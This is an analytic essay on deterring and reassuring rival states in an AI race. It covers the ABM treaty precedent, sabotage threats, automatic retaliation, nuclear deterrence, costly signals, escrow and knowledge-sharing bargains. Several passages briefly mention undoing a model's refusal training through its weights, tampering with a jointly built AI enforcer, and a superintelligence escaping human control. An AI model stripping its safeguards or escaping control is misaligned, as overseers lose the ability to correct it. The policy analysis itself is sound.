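Forethought and Hendrycks et al. take the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as their model. The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union defend two sites each, and from 1974 only one each. The Soviet Union kept interceptors around Moscow. The United States built a site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build, so cheating was slow and visible. In 1983 the United States spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Americans had years to object, and the radar never threatened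 their ability to retaliate.

The United States withdrew lawfully from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. When the treaty lapsed in June 2002, the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was much weaker than the United States. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, and later developed new weapons to get past American defences.

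Thirty years would be long enough for Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not intend their standoff to last for decades. But the treaty's members gave up missile defences that barely worked. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Russia could tolerate the US withdrawal from the treaty because its missiles would still get through.

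Both conditions might fail for superintelligence. Protecting an AI system would be extremely valuable and might be quick. If one partner gave six months' notice, the other might have no working threat left by the end of that period, so it would have six months to decide whether to attack. The reason for leaving would also be hard to reject, since every government should want to protect AI from terrorists and criminals. A treaty on AI would therefore need a much longer notice period than the 1972 treaty, and some limit on what a departing state could fortify during that period.

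### Can machines make the promise binding?

Forethought's stronger proposals would use AI to hold states to a deal. The first, automatic retaliation, addresses the problem that a government may see no point in retaliating once a rival has cheated, because the threat has already failed and retaliation would only bring more harm. It deters cheating only if the rival knows about it in advance.

The closest precedent for automatic retaliation is the Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to most accounts, as summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter would alert the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack, then wait for a reply. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. On this account the system was only partly automatic, because people would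 still have launched the missiles. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, which weakened it as a deterrent. A state that wanted its rival to believe in such a system would have to open it to inspection, but an inspector who learned how the system recognised cheating would also learn how to fool it. One inspection would not be enough either. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, and a government could probably remove a commitment to retaliate in the same way after the inspectors left.

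Automatic retaliation would be dangerous even if both sides believed it would happen. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz warns that developers would have to train warning systems on simulated data, because there have been too few real attacks to learn from. Systems for detecting breaches of an AI treaty would have the same problem. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

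If the response were nuclear, the system would also conflict with governments' statements that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle in November 2024, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, there are still no agreed definitions or ways to enforce it. Milder automatic penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies or shared computing power, would be easier to accept but might have little effect on a state that already had superintelligence.

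The second device is a system that would damage its owner's assets if the owner cheated. It might, for example, shut down a state's own data centres if that state tried to seize everything. The other side would find this harder to verify than the presence of a machine. Forethought points out that even if the system were designed to detect any breach, the other side might be unable to confirm that it was doing so. The owner could also build a second AI project out of the system's reach. Even if the first system were honest, it would help design its successors, and the commitment would have to survive every new generation. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult. A commitment that nobody could remove would also be risky, because it might stop developers from correcting an AI with dangerous goals.

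Forethought hopes that both states could verify the third device, a joint military force run by AI, because they would design it together. Each could examine the code, the training data and the hardware before the force had any weapons.

That may be true between equals. If one state were much better at AI, it might hide a flaw that its partner's engineers could not find. Suspicion alone could wreck the project. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American training run or merely claim to have done so, and that either could stop the United States from trusting its own models. The enforcer would also have to stay stronger than both its creators. If a state's private AI improved faster than the shared one, the enforcer could become too weak to restrain that state, even without any tampering.

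Forethought also suggests merging some of the two powers' functions so that each depends on the other, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Each power could check such a merger more easily than the inner workings of an AI, because it would run part of the shared system itself. But dependence takes a long time to build, and a superintelligence might help its owner replace whatever the other power supplied.

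States have most reason to sign a deal early, but the technology for all these enforcement mechanisms may mature only later. Forethought accepts that early versions would be relatively untested and that officials might find them too strange to rely on. It is still more hopeful than not, partly because states could combine several mechanisms. Combining them would help most if they failed for different reasons, but a hidden AI project would defeat nearly all of them.

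### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

The end of the sabotage threat would matter much less if the weaker state kept a working nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think it probably would keep one. They describe three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate: destroy all its weapons at once, cut the communications that carry a launch order, or shoot down whatever it fires. AI could help with each, but the attacker would need to be nearly certain of success.

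An attacker would need near-perfect reliability to be confident of destroying all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. If the rival has 100 of them and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. To get above 90%, the attacker would need 99.9% reliability against every target. One surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

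The defender can often make the attacker's task harder without advanced technology. Fearon expects defenders to use decoys, and Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the commander concludes that the country has been destroyed, so disabling the government in London would not guarantee the attacker's safety.

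Delaney agrees that even superintelligence would struggle, at least early on. Nuclear command systems can be kept off outside networks, and he doubts that more exotic methods, such as using swarms of tiny drones to block missile launchers, would work completely, so dozens of warheads might survive. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming manuscript in which Coates concludes that, given the technical conditions, even a state that had powerful AI to itself would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

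Pimpale takes the opposite view, arguing that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the advantage would reverse. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines. Each measure the rival took to protect its arsenal might cost more than the leader's countermeasure.

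Winter-Levy and Lalwani would reply that large construction projects take time and rivals can see them. They concede that AI might also improve the analysis of data a state already collects, which rivals might not notice. If AI advanced faster than other states could adapt, their arsenals could be exposed for dangerous periods. Adapting can be slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, is not due until 2031. Netting and decoys are much quicker to deploy. On balance, a disarming strike looks unlikely soon after superintelligence arrives, but there is less reason to be confident about the decade after.

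As long as nuclear deterrence holds, the weaker state has less reason to attack preventively. In the preventive-war calculation, if its arsenal reduced the harm from a betrayal from 100 to 40, it would accept a 50% risk of betrayal before attacking, instead of 20%. It would also keep real bargaining power. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can make Russia do.

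That bargaining power is strongest on matters of survival. In Forethought's example, nuclear weapons might let the losing side keep its original 10 units instead of falling to one. They would not secure the 5,000 it had been promised, because a threat to start a nuclear war over unpaid resources would be hard to believe. An equal split would still be well worth agreeing to, since a state that values resources logarithmically would value a 50-50 gamble between 10,000 units and 10 at only about 316 units. But the leader would have almost as much to gain from breaking the deal as before.

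Relying on nuclear weapons would have its own dangers. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind could push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, or to launch on warning, before any enemy weapon had landed. Horowitz expects states to take more risks with AI when they doubt that their forces could survive an attack. A government might move its launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which would make its arsenal harder to destroy but an accident more likely.

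An arsenal would also not help against a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Threats of retaliation restrain governments because governments have cities and people to protect, and an escaped AI might care about neither. The case for sabotaging a reckless project early would therefore remain.

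## Could reassurance do the work better than threats?

Reassurance could help while a rival is still unsure what advanced AI will bring, but it would do much less to calm a rival that was certain of being dominated. Patell and Guest, who make the most detailed case for reassurance, want the United States to consider a strategy of restraint. It would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival, even if it easily could. The United States would do this out of self-interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal power would severely harm even the winner. At points in the Cold War, it likewise designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war.

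Restraint requires less of the leader than a power-sharing agreement does. In Forethought's example, a restrained winner would keep the loser from falling to a single unit, but it would not owe the loser 5,000 units.

### Why sincerity is not enough

A leader's signal of restraint must stay believable after the leader becomes far stronger, when the usual penalties for breaking a promise may no longer matter to it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

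They also describe a type-shift problem. In political science, a state's "type" is the characteristics that others cannot observe, in this case its appetite for domination. Most signalling models assume that a state's type never changes. In practice, a penalty large enough to restrain one president could be too small to restrain a successor with a greater appetite for domination.

The government may also have to answer for companies it does not control. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

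### Four ways to make a promise expensive

Verbal assurances alone are weak evidence of peaceful aims, because an aggressive government can offer them too. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the two presidents agreed at Shenzhen in November that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work. Patell and Guest still see some use in regular diplomacy, because it gives a rival fresh evidence of the leader's aims and lets the leader learn whether its assurances are believed.

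A costly signal is stronger evidence if only a peaceful government would send it. Patell and Guest's models show how hard this is to arrange. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 units by dominating its rivals, a restrained leader would gain nothing, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war.

**Sunk costs** fall on the leader at once, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops in a crisis is partly a sunk cost. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would also win the 100. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the leader incur the cost, since an aggressive leader would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would.

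**Installment costs**, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country, come later but are just as unavoidable, and they fail for the same reason.

**Tying hands** means making a commitment that harms the leader only if it breaks its word. For example, a president might stake the nation's reputation on a public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty. If breaking the vow meant losing 100 or more, even an aggressive leader would keep it, and the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced. But reputation is unlikely to be worth that much to a state on the verge of dominance.

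Patell and Guest suggest ways to make American promises of restraint harder to break. American developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how their AI systems should behave. The government could promote officials with a record of restraint, let more members of Congress see secret AI weapons programmes, and consult Congress before any first strike. A consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an automated first strike. Such reforms could also alarm rivals by suggesting that new AI weapons were on the way.

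**Reducible costs** are costs that the leader bears at the start but can recover through its later behavior. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense if war comes, because fewer people die, so building them shows that it is ready to fight. To signal restraint, a leader would have to bear a cost that it recovers by keeping the peace. Patell and Guest find this more promising than a public vow because the penalty is material and does not depend on angry voters or foreign governments. In the example, though, the recoverable cost would still have to be at least 100.

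### Putting domination out of reach

A more ambitious approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten its rivals' survival. The leader's AI systems might lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet ensure such refusals, and a rival would struggle to confirm that the leader had no other systems without these limits. Even an AI that did only ordinary science might invent something with military uses, and a guarantee broad enough to prevent that could also block much useful research.

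Patell and Guest describe three more speculative devices. In an **escrow** arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable and return it only if the leader kept its promise. A leader could wait for the refund and then attack, so the best deposit is one the leader can use while the third party still holds it. The United States could put a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and operate them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant United States might try to take the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

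The size of the deposit is harder to decide, since a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country with superintelligence. Patell and Guest raise the possibility of depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful.

**Active shields**, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons built to be hard or impossible to use offensively. A missile might fire only after its sensors had detected an attack, but its owner would have an incentive to fool the sensors with a fake attack, and an enemy would have an incentive to hide a real one. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location. But shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal.

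**Automatic degradation** resembles Forethought's system that damages its owner's assets after a breach. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Once a party complained of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar vote could stop the automatic penalty after a false alarm, but it might also let a dominant state escape punishment.

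Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these devices today, and they are not sure it should.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest conclude that it is hard to prove restraint to a rival that is sure it will be dominated, but considerably easier if the rival is realistically uncertain. Such a rival might doubt that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries.

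The earlier figures for preventive war show how much this matters. Suppose a rival would lose 20 from a conflict and 100 from a betrayal. If it is certain of American dominance, it attacks when it puts the risk of betrayal above 20%. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would then achieve it, the overall chance of dominance is 30%. It will then wait unless it thinks a dominant America would be more than about 67% likely to betray it. A few modest measures might keep its suspicion below that level.

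The assurance might also only need to last a few years, if the rival expects to catch up. But visible recursive self-improvement would remove much of the doubt, and measures that had prevented conflict until then might suddenly be too weak.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr goes further than Patell and Guest and would give up the threat of sabotage altogether. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts: a formal promise not to attack rival AI projects, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience against attacks and accidents. He considers resilience the most important.

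| Question | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| May a state attack a rival's AI project? | Yes, if it threatens to bring dominance or a loss of control | No, and states should formally promise not to |
| Should a state protect its own projects? | Only in ways that leave them open to sabotage by other states | Yes, by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening them |
| How might superintelligence arrive? | Quite possibly through a recursion that quickly widens a lead | Through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others |

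The two strategies conflict most sharply over fortification. Mazarr argues that a state would have less to fear if its AI could survive an attack and it could retaliate, much as nuclear powers gain security from forces that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a rival hardened its projects and ignored demands for transparency, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, Beijing could mistake American precautions for the start of a breakout.

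Mazarr's proposal that the United States hide parts of its AI work also conflicts with his wish for it to know as much as possible about China's. If China hid parts of its work too, each government would know less about the other's and have more reason to assume the worst.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related proposal. It recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

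Mazarr's plan relies on progress being gradual and uneven. He expects discoveries to take years to test and turn into products, and thinks that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for raw intelligence to master quickly. If he is right, no one could gain total dominance in a single moment. The more likely dangers would be a series of separate harms, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid or an AI system that escapes control. Wrecking a rival's data centres would be a poor remedy for most of them.

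He accepts that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this. Anthropic's acceleration during 2026 built up over many months, which fits his view, but METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. If recursive self-improvement widened a lead quickly, fortification would protect whoever was ahead, and the trailing state would have promised not to use its best means of stopping the leader.

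### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

A leader could also give its rival a reason not to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the rival stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

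In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to reach "transformative AI", so any discovery might be the last one needed. Reaching it ends the race, benefiting the state that gets there and harming the other.

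Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes for good. The leader is sure to finish first, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard can decide whether they cooperate. In one example, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears only when the stakes of transformative AI are high. When they cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader would not share at any gap. When ordinary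 AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up even if it gets nothing in return.

A race is decisive when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, which is different from having high stakes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

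Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when one side cannot see what the other is doing. If the laggard can do research in secret, the bargain can still hold when the breakthrough is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or costly. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it has to share one on a fixed schedule. That can work too, but bad luck may end the deal, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has run out of discoveries to share from one that is cheating. They did not test a race in which neither side could monitor the other, and they leave open how real states would measure a "unit" of knowledge.

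Sharing knowledge can persuade a rival to stay out of the race when payment would not. If the leader pays the rival to stay out, the gap grows until the rival is no longer a threat, and then the leader can stop paying. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal, which is the commitment problem again. Sharing discoveries keeps the rival close enough to resume the race. The bargain still depends on that threat, but it is milder than sabotage.

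The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is Stafford and Trager's real-world example. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons, and many countries without them rejected it as unequal. The final text of 1968 also promised help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances partly explain this, however, and some studies have found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb.

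The GovAI model barely addresses sharing superintelligence itself. The leader keeps the final discovery, the game ends, and the laggard is worse off in every later period for having lost. The model also leaves out war and sabotage, so it cannot show whether a laggard that feared for its survival would attack first. At most, such a bargain could keep the race calmer while states negotiated what should come after it.

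### Would any state believe it?

Hendrycks and Khoja reject reassurance in one sentence: "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is strong when dominance looks certain, because most signals in Patell and Guest's own models are then worthless or far too small. It is less convincing for the years before, when a rival has many doubts and a small improvement in trust could keep it from attacking.

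Even proof that a leader had no wish to conquer anyone would not reassure rivals who fear it might lose control of its AI. To ease that fear, the leader would have to slow down or let others check its safety measures.

### A threat is only half of a bargain

Threats depend on assurances too. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this conditional promise from general reassurance. Patell and Guest's restraint amounts to general reassurance, "I mean you no harm", while a threat of sabotage must come with the conditional promise, "if you comply, I will not harm you".

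A strong state's threats are often easier to believe than its promise to hold back if its demands are met. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes threats more credible and assurances less so. They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a confrontation with China. Respondents were more willing to accept Beijing's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Making China stronger made its threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a history of restraint made the assurances more credible. Officials in a real crisis might reason differently, but the pattern fits some well-known failures of coercion. Saddam Hussein, for example, had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he expected Washington to overthrow him anyway.

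Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that states that make threats face an "assurance dilemma", because whatever makes a threat more credible tends to weaken the promise not to punish a target that complies. Strong states get their way with threats only about a third of the time.

This dilemma applies to MAIM. Suppose a state would gain 300 units from an uninterrupted race and lose 100 if a rival sabotaged it. If racing brings sabotage 80% of the time and complying brings it 10% of the time, the state expects to lose 20 by racing and 10 by complying, so it complies. Now suppose the rival hides more malware in the state's data centres. Sabotage after a race becomes 85% likely, but the risk to a compliant state rises to 45%. The state now expects to lose 40 by racing and 45 by complying, so the stronger threat leads it to race.

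The state that is behind would have particular difficulty reassuring its rival, because sabotage would help it catch up even if the leader was obeying the rules. China would have to convince the United States that it would leave a compliant American project alone, and the United States would have to convince China that it would do the same for a compliant Chinese one. Libya's experience will not help the United States do this. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances that Washington would not try to remove him, and the United States joined the military intervention against his government in 2011.

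A combined strategy would therefore set out the limits of the threat as carefully as the threat itself. Scher and colleagues, for example, want any force under their draft treaty to stop once the danger is gone. States could replace Mazarr's blanket promise with a narrower one never to attack AI projects that stay below an agreed red line. They could also harden power grids, hospitals and ordinary commercial AI while leaving their largest research sites exposed. They would need inspections to make that division believable, since a protected commercial data centre could also run a recursion.

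Escrow would fit such a strategy well. A leader that placed chips in another country would reassure its rivals, because the chips could be destroyed and the leader would have agreed to this in advance. Joint off-switches rely on the same idea. Mazarr's full programme of hiding and hardening AI projects would be much harder to include, because it would remove the vulnerability that makes the threat work.
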